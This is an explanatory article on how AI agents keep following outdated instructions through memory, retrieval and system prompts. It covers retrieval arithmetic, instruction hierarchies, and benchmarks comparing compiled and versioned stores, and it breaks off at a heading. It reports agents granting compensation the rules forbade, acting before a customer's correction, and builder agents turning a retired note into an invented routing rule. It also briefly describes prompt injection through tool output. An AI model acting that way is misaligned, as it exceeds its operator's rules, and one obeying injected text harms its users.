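# Keeping AI agents' memory and retrieval in step with their current instructions

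## How agents come to hold outdated instructions

AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out tasks, such as editing files or handling a customer's complaint, with little supervision at each step. Much of what they do depends on guidance that somebody wrote earlier, such as a company policy, a user's standing request, or a developer's document on how its model should behave. Any authoritative text of this sort is a behavioural specification. People revise these texts, but the old wording tends to remain in copies. A stale instruction is guidance that is no longer in force, because it has changed or lapsed, but can still reach the agent.

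Amazon's retail business became a public example in March 2026, though the details are in dispute. Amazon says an engineer contributed to one of several unrelated incidents on its website and app within a week by following "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company attributes the incident to user error, which its systems allowed to have too broad an effect, and says none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

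Press reports described a broader problem. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* cited an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cited the same newspaper for a count of four high-severity incidents in one week, and also reported that someone removed the reference to generative AI before the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, attributed the report of this removal to CNBC.

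The accounts differ on how many incidents involved AI. Amazon says there was one, while the early draft of the document describes a pattern reaching back months. They also differ on what Amazon did next. The Financial Times reported, and Tom's Hardware repeated, that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says the claim of new approval requirements is false. Roytburg's headline goes further than the evidence by blaming the wiki for the website's crashes in general. Amazon attributed the worst-reported outage, which lasted nearly six hours, to an erroneous code deployment, and its statement doesn't specify which incident involved the wiki advice. The disruption that month drew more than 22,000 user reports on the tracking site Downdetector (Fortune, 2026).

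We know only that an engineer acted on advice that a tool inferred from an outdated wiki page. Amazon has not described the page, so it may have contained a rule or just a fact about a system. Because the tool inferred its advice, the wiki may never have contained the sentence the engineer read.

### What an agent has in front of it

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the surrounding program that calls the model in a loop, runs the model's tool calls, and selects the text the model receives. On each call, the model can draw only on its trained weights and its context window, the limited span of text it can take in at once, so a rule that is in neither place has no effect on what the agent does next.

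Everything else sits in a store of documents, notes, indexes and memories from which the agent can fetch text. Retrieval selects passages from the store and places them in the window. Long-term memory is the part of the store that the agent helps to write. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent retrieves relevant items into its active context, updates its memory after the interaction, and maintains the stored knowledge over time. *AgentMemBench* (2026) treats the context window as working memory and divides long-term memory into episodic memory (a record of past experiences) and semantic memory (general knowledge distilled from them). A stale instruction can persist in episodic memory as a log of a decision made under the old rule, or in semantic memory as a lesson that no longer mentions the rule.

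An agent that resets after every task can still misread an old document, but only an agent with persistent memory can carry the mistake into later tasks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) calls agents "always-on" if their behaviour depends on state from earlier interactions, whether or not they run continuously. Keeping these agents safe takes more than checking the current prompt, because a mistake may already be in their memory.

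### Six routes, six ways for a revision to get lost

Guidance reaches an agent by several routes, and a revision has to travel each of them separately.

| Route | What the agent receives | What has to happen before a revision arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Dispositions in the model's weights | The developer trains and releases a new version, and the operator switches to it |
| System prompt | Standing text that the operator places ahead of the conversation | The operator edits every copy of the prompt, and running sessions pick up the edit |
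| Instruction file | A text such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that a coding agent loads when it starts work on a project | Somebody edits the file in each project that has one, and the agent loads it again |
| Retrieved document | Passages from a store | Somebody edits the source, and the indexing software adds the new passages and removes the old ones |
| Saved memory | Notes, summaries and lessons from earlier sessions | The agent or a maintainer finds each note that rests on the old rule and corrects or deletes it |
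| Earlier turns of the session | The conversation so far | The new rule enters the conversation, where the old text usually still stands above it |

Training is the slowest of these. OpenAI publishes a behavioural specification for its models, the Model Spec. The October 2025 edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), combined fixed rules with defaults that developers or users could override. A year later the company reorganised the document around five values, as it announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision retired much of the detailed style guidance and added a subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Publishing a new edition leaves the weights of an existing model exactly as they were.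 (OpenAI has its own rules for which edition counts, which belong to the case for keeping governing rules out of retrieval.)

A system prompt is much quicker to change. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) distinguishes user prompts, which express an immediate request, from system-level instructions, which set higher-priority constraints meant to persist across interactions. That persistence makes system-level instructions useful, but it also lets them go out of date, because people rarely reread a prompt that seems to work. Instruction files have the same weakness, and each project adds another file to keep current.

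Outdated instructions are harder to correct when they come from saved memory than from the other five routes, where somebody can at least name the text that needs changing. A memory may be a paraphrase that the agent wrote unprompted months ago, and often nobody has a list of which memories depend on which rule.

### Why search by similarity ignores time

Most retrieval from document stores and agent memories uses an embedding model, which converts each passage into a vector, or list of numbers. Passages on similar topics get vectors that point in similar directions. The system in *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) is typical. A small embedding model turns each memory into 384 numbers when the memory enters the store, and the system caches them. The same model converts each query in the same way. The system scores every memory against the query, discards those scoring below 0.3 and returns the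 highest-scoring ones until the slots are full.

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) uses the same measure:

$$\cos(q,m)=\frac{q\cdot m}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}$$

Here *q* is the vector of the query and *m* is the vector of a stored passage. The numerator multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so that only direction counts and the score lies between −1 and 1. The formula doesn't include a date, so a passage's age could affect its score only if the vector itself reflected that age, and *TEMPS* (2026) points out that the encoders that produce these vectors were not trained to make temporal distinctions.

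Consider a shop whose policy page used to read "refunds within 30 days" and now reads "refunds within 60 days". A customer asks, "How long do I have to send this back?" If every vector has length 1, the gap between the two scores is

$$q\cdot m_{60}-q\cdot m_{30}=q\cdot(m_{60}-m_{30})$$

The two sentences differ in a single number, so the difference between their vectors is short and roughly encodes "sixty rather than thirty". The question contains no number, so its vector is unlikely to point much either way along that direction, and the product is close to zero. Which sentence ranks first therefore has nothing to do with which one is in force. The problem is worse when a customer writes "I thought I had 30 days", because the question then shares a number with the withdrawn rule.

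Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so swapping the two vectors does not change the score. A high score may suggest that two passages concern the same rule, but it cannot indicate which one superseded the other.

In *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu (2026) illustrates the problem with the same change from 30 to 60 days and measures it on a small synthetic set of versioned policies. Plain cosine search ranked the right passage first for 31.0% of the held-out questions, and its stale-answer rate was 35.0%.

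Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, stored every version of 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for, then asked for the current value without naming it. On the 468 test questions, cosine search ranked an outdated version first 53.0% of the time. BM25, an older method that scores shared words, did so 59.2% of the time, so the weakness is not limited to embeddings.

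Murshed also tested a harder and more natural condition, in which the first statement gives a person's full name and later ones use a short form. The share of questions on which cosine search ranked the current version first fell from 46.4% to 11.1%. Similarly, a policy amendment that reads "the period in section 4 is now 60 days" shares fewer words with a customer's question than the original section did, and the original may well outrank it for that reason alone.

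Searching by similarity can find some conflicting rules and miss others. *Policy Central* (2026), a study of deployed police policies, found a 20-hour minimum and a 16-hour minimum that were each other's nearest neighbour by embedding, so a search would easily bring them up together. In another conflict, one rule forbade narcotics officers from ever wearing uniform off duty while another required uniform on extra-duty jobs, and neither rule was among the other's twenty nearest neighbours. The study tested for conflict, which need not mean that one rule replaced the other. Still, a search for text that resembles an old rule is likely to miss some remnants of it.

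Coding agents mostly avoid embeddings. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven of them and found none that retrieves code by vector; they rely on text search, file patterns and instruction files that the harness finds automatically. The arithmetic above doesn't apply to these agents, but the difficulty remains because a text search for "refund" also returns both versions.

### One rule, changed on one day

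Suppose the shop lengthens its refund period on 1 June, and on 10 June a customer asks about something bought 45 days earlier. This is a changed-rule case because the revision changes the correct outcome from a refusal to a refund. A purchase made 10 days earlier would not show which rule the agent is following, since both rules lead to the same answer.

An employee can correct the policy page, the shop's source of record for the current text, in a minute, but this doesn't update the copies made from it. A PDF that another department made from the page in spring still contains the old 30-day figure. The search index also contains it until the next indexing run, because the system embedded the old version of the page. If that run adds the new page without removing the old passages, the index will keep both permanently. The support agent's system prompt contains a line that somebody paraphrased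 from the policy a year ago, and a chat opened on 31 May still has the old passage earlier in its history.

The agent's memory also contains notes it wrote itself. One accurately records a refusal in April, on day 38, but is misleading if used as a precedent. The memory may also contain a lesson drawn from several such cases, such as "be firm with late refund requests." That lesson is a derived copy, which is something inferred from a rule and still stored after the rule is gone. It contains neither "30" nor a link to the policy page, so an employee who searches the store for the old number will not find it. Amazon's wiki advice was probably a derived copy.

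Ding and colleagues identify the same gap in the research. When systems replace a stored fact, they rarely re-examine the summaries, skills or commitments derived from it, so these can remain out of date after the fact is corrected. Of the 435 works in their survey, 269 deal with retrieval, 127 with updating and 66 with forgetting. These counts show that researchers have paid much more attention to retrieval than to updating or forgetting, but they don't measure how often deployed agents fail.

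### Authority is a separate matter from age

Developers train models to resolve conflicts between instructions using an instruction hierarchy, which gives some sources priority over others. OpenAI, which calls its version the chain of command, assigns each instruction an authority level and tells the model to prioritize the higher one in a conflict. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) ranks the sources from highest to lowest as system, user, conversation history and tool output, and notes that tool output is usually data but may contain instructions. Tool output ranks low as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page or email that the agent reads.

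The instruction hierarchy can cause an agent to follow a stale instruction over a current one. A retrieved policy normally arrives as tool output, which has the lowest rank, even when it is the official current text, while a year-old line in the system prompt has the highest. Some versions of the hierarchy favor the later of two instructions with equal rank, but that does not help when the ranks differ. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a few fixed tiers are too coarse for agents that draw on many sources. A company's own policy store, for example, has no obvious tier.

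### Three failures that look alike from outside

The customer who is wrongly told "no" on day 45 cannot tell why, and often the operator cannot either. The current rule may never have entered the context window, which is an omission. The old rule may have entered alongside the current one, which Murshed calls contamination. Or the current rule may have been in the window but the agent did not act on it, which is non-use. Contamination can cause non-use, but non-use also happens when the window contains no old text.

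Reducing omission, where retrieval misses the current fact, can increase contamination, where it also returns an outdated version. In Murshed's test, a system that passes on only the top result omits the current fact more than half the time. When it passes on the top five, the results include the current fact on 98.5% of questions, but they also include an outdated version on 97.4%.

Non-use, where an agent retrieves the current instruction but doesn't act on it, is easy to overlook because a test of retrieval alone counts it as a success. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) measured it in agents that use tools. On the hardest tasks, the retrieved text contained the latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Better retrieval hardly changed the proportion. The experiment was pilot-sized and tested remembered values rather than company policies, and a model might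 follow an explicit rule more reliably. Even so, a team that only improves its search may leave non-use unfixed.

### Four views and where they part

Some researchers and engineers would rewrite the memory store so that it holds only current rules, arguing that an agent cannot follow text that no longer exists. Others would keep every version and mark which is in force, typically with a validity interval, the period during which a rule applies. A third approach leaves the store unchanged and has the agent check each remembered rule against its source before using it. A fourth keeps governing rules out of retrieval and delivers them through a fixed channel that search results cannot displace. The four approaches can be combined, and the disagreement is mainly about which to rely on most.

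Much of the disagreement is about whether a model that sees old and new guidance together follows the new. If models do this reliably, labeling each version is enough, and deleting old ones loses history needlessly. Otherwise, outdated guidance in the context is dangerous however well it is labeled. Another dispute is whether replacing the source document is enough, since a single rule can leave many derived copies. A store that looks clean may still contain the April lesson about late refunds. The last dispute is over which sources may overrule a stored instruction. An agent that never lets retrieved text correct its standing instructions will keep refusing the customer on day 45, but if it accepts any text that looks newer, an attacker can change those instructions too.

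## The case for rewriting the store so that only current rules remain

Supporters of rewriting the store want every revision to overwrite the old text in the agent's notes, prompts or linked facts, so that the agent can no longer find a withdrawn rule. They often call this compiling, by analogy with software. The company's documents are the source code, and the agent runs on the compiled version. In the shop's case, the agent would have one note on refunds with the figure "60 days", and the 30-day page would sit in an archive that the agent never searches.

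Compiling also settles which version of a rule is in force before a customer writes in. The compiler decides once per revision, with all the documents available, and a person can inspect the result before it affects anyone. An agent that searches raw documents has to decide each time a customer writes in, using only the passages the search returned. *LLM Wiki* (karpathy, 2026), a short design note on GitHub that several programmers have since built systems on, describes knowledge as "compiled once and then kept current".

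Giving a low-cost model only the current record can make it much more accurate. Wild, Takahashi and Uraki (2026), in *Ingest-Time Fact Compilation for Cost-Efficient and Reliable Question Answering over Revised Corpora*, generated records about 80 invented entities, with three to five revisions of each attribute, and mixed in drafts, test entries, revocations and deletions. When DeepSeek V4 Flash, a low-cost model, had to pick the valid record out of 64, it gave the right value, source and revision in 1 of 30 trials. When it received a single compiled record, it got all three right in every one of 30 trials. GLM 5.2, a stronger model, averaged about 73% on raw records in a smaller sample.

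The records contained facts, such as who owns a risk, but no behavioural rules. The compiled record already held the right answer, so the experiment measures how hard the sorting is for a weak reader, not how often a compiler would sort wrongly. The cheap model also answered every question that involved only corrections and deletions correctly from the raw records as well as the compiled one, so plain supersession didn't cause its errors.

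*TEPA* (2026), a study of revocable agent memory, identifies a key failure case in which facts reverse and an agent whose memory only grows can score below an agent with no memory. The study's remedy is to move revoked items out of the active set, which supports putting old guidance out of the agent's reach more than deleting it.

### From a changed document to a released agent

A person or program first has to notice that a document has changed. Companies add pages, edit others in place and archive a few, often without listing the changes. A change can also be noticed too late. *Streaming Knowledge Compilation* (2026) gives the example of a financial wiki compiled by an analyst on Friday evening and out of date by Monday morning, before anyone has queried it. Its method combines daily patches with less frequent full recompilations.

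The compiler then extracts the rules. Wild and colleagues have a cheap model rewrite each passage as statements that make sense on their own, so that "it applies from Monday" would become "the 60-day refund period applies from 1 June". Subtle errors are easy to make at this step. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which describes a system that turns policy prose into machine-readable rules, warns that models can generate plausible but incorrect rules, and that a compact rule language might not capture temporal constraints. A revised policy's effective date is one such constraint.

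The next step is to resolve conflicts. The scheme of Wild and colleagues considers only production entries, excludes drafts and future-dated entries, and selects the highest revision among those that remain. A revocation removes the document it names, and sources from a rule's owner or a regulator outrank imported copies. If the selected entry is a deletion that has taken effect, the scheme returns "unknown" rather than an older value.

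All of this assumes that the documents carry dates and statuses, but sometimes only a person knows which version is current. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests a coding agent in that situation by having it write a support policy for a simulated retailer. Some of the retailer's records disagree and nothing in them shows which is correct, so the agent has to ask the client. A compiler that never asks will have to guess. One programmer who commented on karpathy's note has a stricter rule that a serious contradiction halts the update until a person resolves it.

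Rewriting is mostly bookkeeping, but there is a lot of it. A single new source may affect 10 to 15 pages, by karpathy's estimate. In *Context2Agent Bench*, Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026) gave their coding agents a guide with instructions to limit each note to one topic, include its source, and copy names and numbers exactly. Where a source disagrees with a note, the compiler must decide which is current and record the decision. After every change, it checks that no note still gives an outdated value.

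Once the new store has passed its tests, the operator switches the agent to it and keeps the old one as a backup. *Dreams*, in Anthropic's Claude Platform Docs, describes a similar process for agent memories. A job reads a memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a separate store in which the latest value replaces stale or contradicted entries. This leaves the original unchanged, so the operator can review the new store and discard it if necessary. The job is poorly suited to a single policy change because it synthesises rather than edits, and telling it to alter one particular sentence generally has no effect. The operator has to make that edit directly in the new store.

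### Testing a rewritten agent

A rewrite can fail to add the new rule, or it can damage rules that nobody meant to change. Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, developed a procedure that measures both. An engineer writes a specification of the agent's tools, policies and decisions. One coding agent turns the specification into tests, each of which must trace back to one of its clauses. A second agent, which cannot see 30 to 60% of the tests, edits the prompt until all the visible ones pass. A third agent then writes deliberately faulty prompts, such as one that skips the identity check. The mutation score is the share of these faulty prompts that the visible tests catch.

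When the specification changes, the second agent starts from the old prompt and works only against tests for the new version. Afterwards the system runs the old tests that ought still to pass. The share that do is the Spec Update Regression Score:

$$\text{SURS}=\frac{\lvert\{t\in T_{\text{inv}}: t \text{ passes on the new agent}\}\rvert}{\lvert T_{\text{inv}}\rvert}$$

Here $T_{\text{inv}}$ is the set of old tests for behaviour that the revision leaves alone.

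Suppose the shop had 12 tests for its 30-day policy. Two of them expect refusals on days 38 and 45, which are wrong under the new policy, so the shop drops them. The other ten check things like whether the agent verifies identity, gives a refund on day 10 and refuses one on day 90. If the rewritten prompt has lost the identity check and the new agent fails only that test, it scores 90%. If nobody updated the prompt at all, the agent still refuses the customer on day 45, but it passes all ten remaining tests and scores 100%. A high score is therefore good evidence that the rewrite broke little, but it doesn't show that the agent follows the new rule, which needs its own tests.

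Rehan's results show the same split. Across four specifications with three trials each, 11 of 12 original versions reached a prompt that passed every visible test, but only 7 of 12 revised versions did. Among the successful runs, the regression score averaged 97%, while the average pass rate on hidden tests fell from 97% for the originals to 78% for the revisions. These averages exclude the failed runs, so they somewhat overstate the method's performance. Most failed runs were one or two visible tests short. Often, ambiguous wording in the specification had produced conflicting tests, and the coding agent kept breaking one test as it fixed another. The experiment used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its revisions mainly added tools and branches or tightened policies, so replacing one rule with another might be easier or harder.

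### Six stages of changing policy

Context2Agent Bench is the most direct test of rewriting so far, because it uses behavioural rules that keep changing. A builder agent reads a fictional company's documents, chats and software manuals, then builds a customer-support agent. Devanathan and colleagues then take the documents away, and the support agent handles tickets from simulated customers using only what the builder gave it. After the first build, the company's policies are updated five times, making six stages, and each time the builder has to revise the agent in place without a changelog.

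There are 668 tickets in three settings. Redwood Inference, a company that hosts AI models, starts with 26 documents and ends with 79, and builders may choose any design. Skyway Air, an airline, has over 10,000 documents, few of which contain rules that matter, and each builder must build six prescribed designs. A limit of 12,000 tokens (units of text) per model call stops the support agent from reading everything. The third setting uses a fixed set of 67 Redwood tickets with documents damaged in controlled ways. Seven builder models produced 50 complete runs and 15,571 conversations. Every support agent ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so differences between them come from what the builders made.

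A program checks each ticket's final state, including the payments made and the team assigned, and the ticket passes only if every check does. A judge model separately estimates four diagnostic measures. Rule recall is the share of needed rules that the built agent contains, and rule precision is the share of the agent's rule versions that are in force. Customer recall is the share of decisive details that the agent got from the customer, and customer precision is the share of its questions aimed at such details. The judge must quote the agent's files to credit a rule, and a program rejects any quotation that doesn't appear in them word for word.

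After each update, Devanathan and colleagues sort the tickets by what happened to the rules behind them. Skyway Air's pass rates, pooled over six builders, were as follows.

| What the support agent works from | New rule | Unchanged rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of extracted facts and their links | 59% | 53% | 55% |
| Compiled notes, explored with shell commands | 57% | 56% | 51% |
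| Compiled prompts and workflows, no search | 57% | 54% | 51% |
| Raw documents, explored with shell commands | 56% | 52% | 45% |
| Compiled notes, searched through an index | 49% | 45% | 46% |
| Raw documents, searched through an index | 47% | 41% | 34% |

The raw-document designs score 11 to 13 points lower on changed-rule tickets than on new-rule tickets, and the compiled designs score 3 to 7 points lower (at most 6 by the table's rounded figures). But the two groups contain different tickets, and one group may just be harder. A cleaner comparison is between designs that differ only in whether the builder compiled the documents. With shell commands, which let an agent list, search and open files, compiling adds 1 point on new rules and 6 on changed ones. With a search index, it adds 2 and 12. Compiling helps most where a rule has changed, as its advocates would predict.

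How the agent searches the text matters about as much. Agents using shell commands scored 9 to 10 points higher overall than agents using a search index, on both raw documents and compiled notes. On changed rules, an agent with shell access to raw documents did about as well as one searching compiled notes through an index. An agent with a shell can check a page's headings and see a "draft" marker before relying on the page, while an index returns isolated passages. Even the best design failed on 45% of changed-rule tickets.

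Old rules may not be the main reason for those failures. On the two Skyway tickets that ran through all six stages, compensation for a delay rose from $150 to $175 at the third stage. In 288 attempts after the change, no agent paid the old $150. The raw-document agent that Devanathan and colleagues follow in detail made different mistakes. It paid $200, a figure from a decoy page, and often missed a second payment that the customer was due. Its index contained less than half of the clauses that the ticket required. Claude Opus 5.5's compiled notes passed all six stages of this ticket, even though they still held four superseded rule versions at the end. So part of the benefit of compiling probably comes from gathering a rule's scattered conditions in one place, which would help even if no rule ever went out of date.

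### Missing rules, old rules and invented ones

A builder that deletes aggressively risks deleting a current rule, which on this benchmark does more harm than keeping an outdated one, at least at first. Agents with shell access to raw documents kept outdated copies of nearly a third of their active rules, yet scored only 1 to 6 points below the compiled prompts in each ticket category. On one hotel-refund ticket, agents holding three or four old versions passed all 14 attempts.

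Agents tolerate stale rules only up to a point. Among Skyway tickets for which the agent had every rule it needed, about seven in ten passed, but this fell to roughly one in three once six or more stale versions had accumulated. Missing a decisive customer detail halved the rate again. Devanathan and colleagues conclude that long-run maintenance requires pruning. I expect they are right, but the measurement shows only that old versions were present, not that they caused the failures. A rule with six old versions may also be a complicated one that agents would get wrong anyway.

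The benchmark's clearest warning comes from a test in which a rule was missing. In one variant of the Redwood documents, Devanathan and colleagues removed the clause naming the teams that handle audit log exports and left a line saying that ownership was pending. The right response was to leave the team field alone or pass the ticket to a person. Only 8 of 70 attempts passed, and 57 sent the ticket to a team called Eng Platform. In the paper's main text, the researchers trace this choice to a retired note, marked as no longer applicable, which they say was the only place that named the team. In the appendix, they instead trace it to an emergency contact on an escalation page, and add that all seven builders had written a routing line into their agents.

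On either account, the builder turned text that didn't govern the case into what looked like a current rule. The support agent couldn't tell, because the rewrite had removed the context that would have shown this. The deletion rule of Wild and colleagues suggests a partial fix, which is for the builder to add a note to the store saying that no routing rule is in force and that a person should decide.

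Rewriting also does little to make agents apply the rules they have. In every setting, most failed checks involved a rule that the built agent already contained. One Skyway customer politely asked for compensation that the rules did not allow, and agents paid in 23 of the 31 attempts where they had the rule. On another ticket, the customer misstated the number of passengers and meant to correct it a message later. All 144 attempts failed, mostly because the agent paid before the correction came. However, no agent obeyed a crude hidden command to issue a $500 credit.

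Each combination of builder, setting and design ran only once, so a gap of a point or two between designs could easily be chance. The 12-point gap on changed rules is less likely to be chance, but it comes from one fictional airline and one runtime model, and a stronger model might sort raw documents better. The contradictory pages also had visible dates or labels such as "draft", which real ones often lack. The paper's appendix for full per-stage results is still a placeholder.

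### Lost history, new errors and missed files

An agent that overwrites a rule can't restore it from memory later. *MoM* (2026) tested this with remembered facts. A mistaken update replaced a value, and a later message retracted the update without repeating the original value. A memory that kept old versions recovered the original in every case where it had accepted the mistake, while the same memory with retention switched off never did.

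Advocates of rewriting reply that the history can be kept somewhere the agent doesn't look. In karpathy's design, the raw sources never change and the wiki sits in git, a version-control system that records every edit. That is enough for audits and for undoing a bad release, but it doesn't help an agent that needs the earlier rule in the middle of a conversation. If the shop applies its 60-day period only to purchases made from 1 June, the 30-day rule still governs a purchase from May, and a rewrite that removes it is wrong. The compiler has to recognise that both periods are current, each for its own purchases. Version graphs, which link every revision to the one it replaced, don't require the compiler to make that distinction.

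The evidence that rewriting introduces errors is stronger. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve without memory and had the model write lessons from the correct solutions. When it revised the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy on those puzzles fell to 53% by the tenth round. Accuracy stayed at 100%, even after 50 rounds, when it wrote the lessons from the whole set at once.

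They then tested the possible causes separately on a larger stream of puzzles. Editing entries in place gave 43.2% accuracy, adding entries without editing or deleting gave 50.0%, adding and deleting without editing gave 64.0%, and keeping the raw records gave 76.6%. Deleting entries therefore helped, and the harm came largely from rewording existing entries. More capable models showed the same pattern. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 78% without memory, rose to 80% when it managed its own memory, and then fell to 68%.

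These were lessons from experience, which have no official text to return to. Because a policy has an official text, a compiler can start again from it at each revision and copy the figures exactly, much like the one-pass method that held up in the experiment. The objection still applies to lessons that an agent wrote itself, such as the shop's "be firm with late refund requests".

Compiling from the source can also introduce errors. When Wild and colleagues had a model rewrite transcripts of press conferences, about one stored fact in forty lacked support in its source, though the rate was zero for Wikipedia text. Such an error is worse than a misreading at query time, because every later read returns it with a source reference attached. One remedy is to store a quotation from the source with each compiled rule and have a program check that the quotation is there, as the judge in Context2Agent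 Bench does. This check catches invented quotations, but not rules that misinterpret a genuine one.

A compiler can also miss a revision. When Redwood's first update added dozens of pages, Claude Sonnet 5.5 looked for changes by modification date and missed the newly added files, and its agent's pass rate dropped sharply. Comparing the contents of files is more reliable than comparing their dates, and rebuilding from everything currently in force removes the need to detect changes. Devanathan and colleagues required a full rebuild on Skyway Air and banned comparisons with earlier copies. Rebuilding costs more, but agents with compiled notes cost less than half as much per ticket to run as those with raw documents, and the saving covered the extra building cost after about 80 tickets.

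Neither remedy covers copies the compiler doesn't track, such as the agent's own lesson from April. To handle those, the system would also have to withdraw whatever it derived from the old rule.

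## The case for keeping every version and marking which is in force

After the shop moves to 60 days, it may still need the 30-day rule for earlier purchases. An auditor also needs the old rule to judge past refusals, and the shop may one day go back to it. Supporters of this view therefore never overwrite a rule. They store each version with its start and end dates. When a customer writes in, an ordinary program checks those dates against the case and gives the agent only the version that applies. The agent still sees a single rule, as it would if the old one had been overwritten, but the rule can differ between customers.

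The best evidence for the audit argument is a test in *Quipu* (2026), which describes a store that keeps dated versions of both its data and its policies. In the test, a policy was amended partway through a run, and the decisions made before the amendment were then replayed. All 50 approvals passed again under the policy in force when they were made, and all 50 failed under the amended one. An auditor who had only the amended policy would have counted 50 correct decisions as violations. The replay was less informative for six refusals, because the store had kept each verdict but discarded the proposed change. An audit therefore needs the facts of each case as well as the old rules.

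Models are also poor at detecting that they have the wrong version. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 3,050 questions about customs rules that Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. Accuracy reached 59.7% at finding the right version when a question only implied its date, but only 26.7% at detecting that the supplied version did not govern the question. If a program filters versions by date, the model does not have to do the harder of these tasks.

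### Two kinds of time

A rule's valid time, or validity interval, is the period during which the rule applies. Its recorded time is the period during which the store's current record includes that version of the rule with those dates. Database engineers use the term "bitemporal" for a store that keeps both.

Law shows why a version needs more than one date. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out that a legislature can publish a provision before it takes effect, apply it to earlier events, or make its start depend on a condition. A correction may also change the official record without changing when the provision applies. Legal search systems often store a single date for both when a provision was published and when it applies.

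With both times in the store, the selection rule is short:

$$F(k,t,s)=\{\,r\in R:\; k_r=k,\;\; a_r\le t<b_r,\;\; c_r\le s<d_r\,\}$$

Here *R* is the set of all records, *k* identifies the rule (such as "refund period"), *t* is the date on which the case depends, and the program consults the records as they stood on date *s*. Record *r* applies from $a_r$ until just before $b_r$, and the store treated it as current from $c_r$ until just before $d_r$. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) specifies a statute query that takes the same three inputs, *k*, *t* and *s*.

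Suppose the shop publishes its change from 30 to 60 days on 1 March, for purchases from 1 April. On 10 April an employee corrects the record so that the change applies from 15 March. Each time, the program closes the recorded period of the existing entries and adds new ones, leaving five in total. In the table, each period excludes its end date.

| Record | Refund period | Purchases it covers | When the store treats it as current |
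|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 days | All | Until 1 March |
| B | 30 days | Before 1 April | 1 March to 10 April |
| C | 60 days | From 1 April | 1 March to 10 April |
| D | 30 days | Before 15 March | From 10 April |
| E | 60 days | From 15 March | From 10 April |

A customer who bought something on 20 March asks for a refund on 5 May, 46 days later. With *t* set to 20 March and *s* to 5 May, the filter returns record E, which gives the customer 60 days, until 19 May, so the agent issues the refund. With *s* set to 5 April instead, the filter returns record B, which gives 30 days, until 19 April. If an agent quoted that deadline on 5 April, it followed the records correctly and the error was in record B.

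The program must also use the right date for *t*. If it used the date of the question, it would give 60 days to everyone who wrote in on 5 May, including a customer who bought on 10 March and is still under the 30-day rule. *Deterministic Legal Agents* addresses this with a separate applicability interval, because a text can be formally in force without applying to a particular case.

The formula returns a set, which makes some errors visible. An empty set means the dates leave a gap. Two records mean either that two versions overlap or that a rule and its exception are both in force. In either case, the program can stop and prompt a person.

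### VersionRAG

*VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a search system built around the order of a document's versions. During indexing, the system reads each document's title and version number from the file name or header, and uses a language model where those are missing. It groups the versions of each document and links each version to the next. Then it cuts the text into passages and tags each one with its document and version.

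The system also records what changed between versions, because a fact like "the refund period rose in version 3" may not appear in any version of the policy. It takes changes from changelogs where they exist. Otherwise, it compares each pair of neighbouring versions and has a model describe the differences.

A model first classifies each question as being about a version's content, the list of versions, or a change. If a content question names a version, the system searches only passages tagged with that version. For a question about a change, it looks up the stored differences. The tag filter is deterministic, but the routing isn't. The model routed 94% to 95% of software questions correctly overall, but only 71% to 78% of those about changes stated in a changelog.

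The software test has 869 questions on 882 document versions, and the legal test has 547 questions on 355 dated versions of five UK Acts. Stuhlmann and colleagues ran each system with four language models, and the table gives the range across the models. GraphRAG builds a general graph of the things a text mentions, while TG-RAG organises its graph by date.

| System | Software documentation | UK legislation |
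|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity search | 34.3–57.6% | 20.7–26.0% |
| GraphRAG | 24.1–39.0% | Not tested |
| TG-RAG | 34.0–52.1% | 13.2–32.2% |
| VersionRAG without stored changes | 78.8–87.4% | 64.5–70.4% |
| VersionRAG | 84.2–94.4% | 67.6–74.8% |

These results replace the first version's comparison of 90% with 58%, which later papers still cite.

Most of the gain comes from the tags, which an operator can use without a graph. With one of the models, a plain filter on document and version reached 85.5% on the software questions, against 86.1% for the graph without stored changes, a difference well within chance. The full graph, which also stores changes, mainly helps with questions about what changed. When no document stated the change, storing it raised the same model's accuracy from 59% to 86%.

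The results don't carry over directly to the refund case. VersionRAG works with version numbers and can't turn a date into a version, and Stuhlmann and colleagues leave in-force dates to future work. A software developer may well mention version 15.14.0 in a question, but customers don't refer to a refund policy by its version number. The software questions are also about facts, and even the legal questions are about what a text contains, while a support agent has to apply a rule to a case.

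### MemStrata

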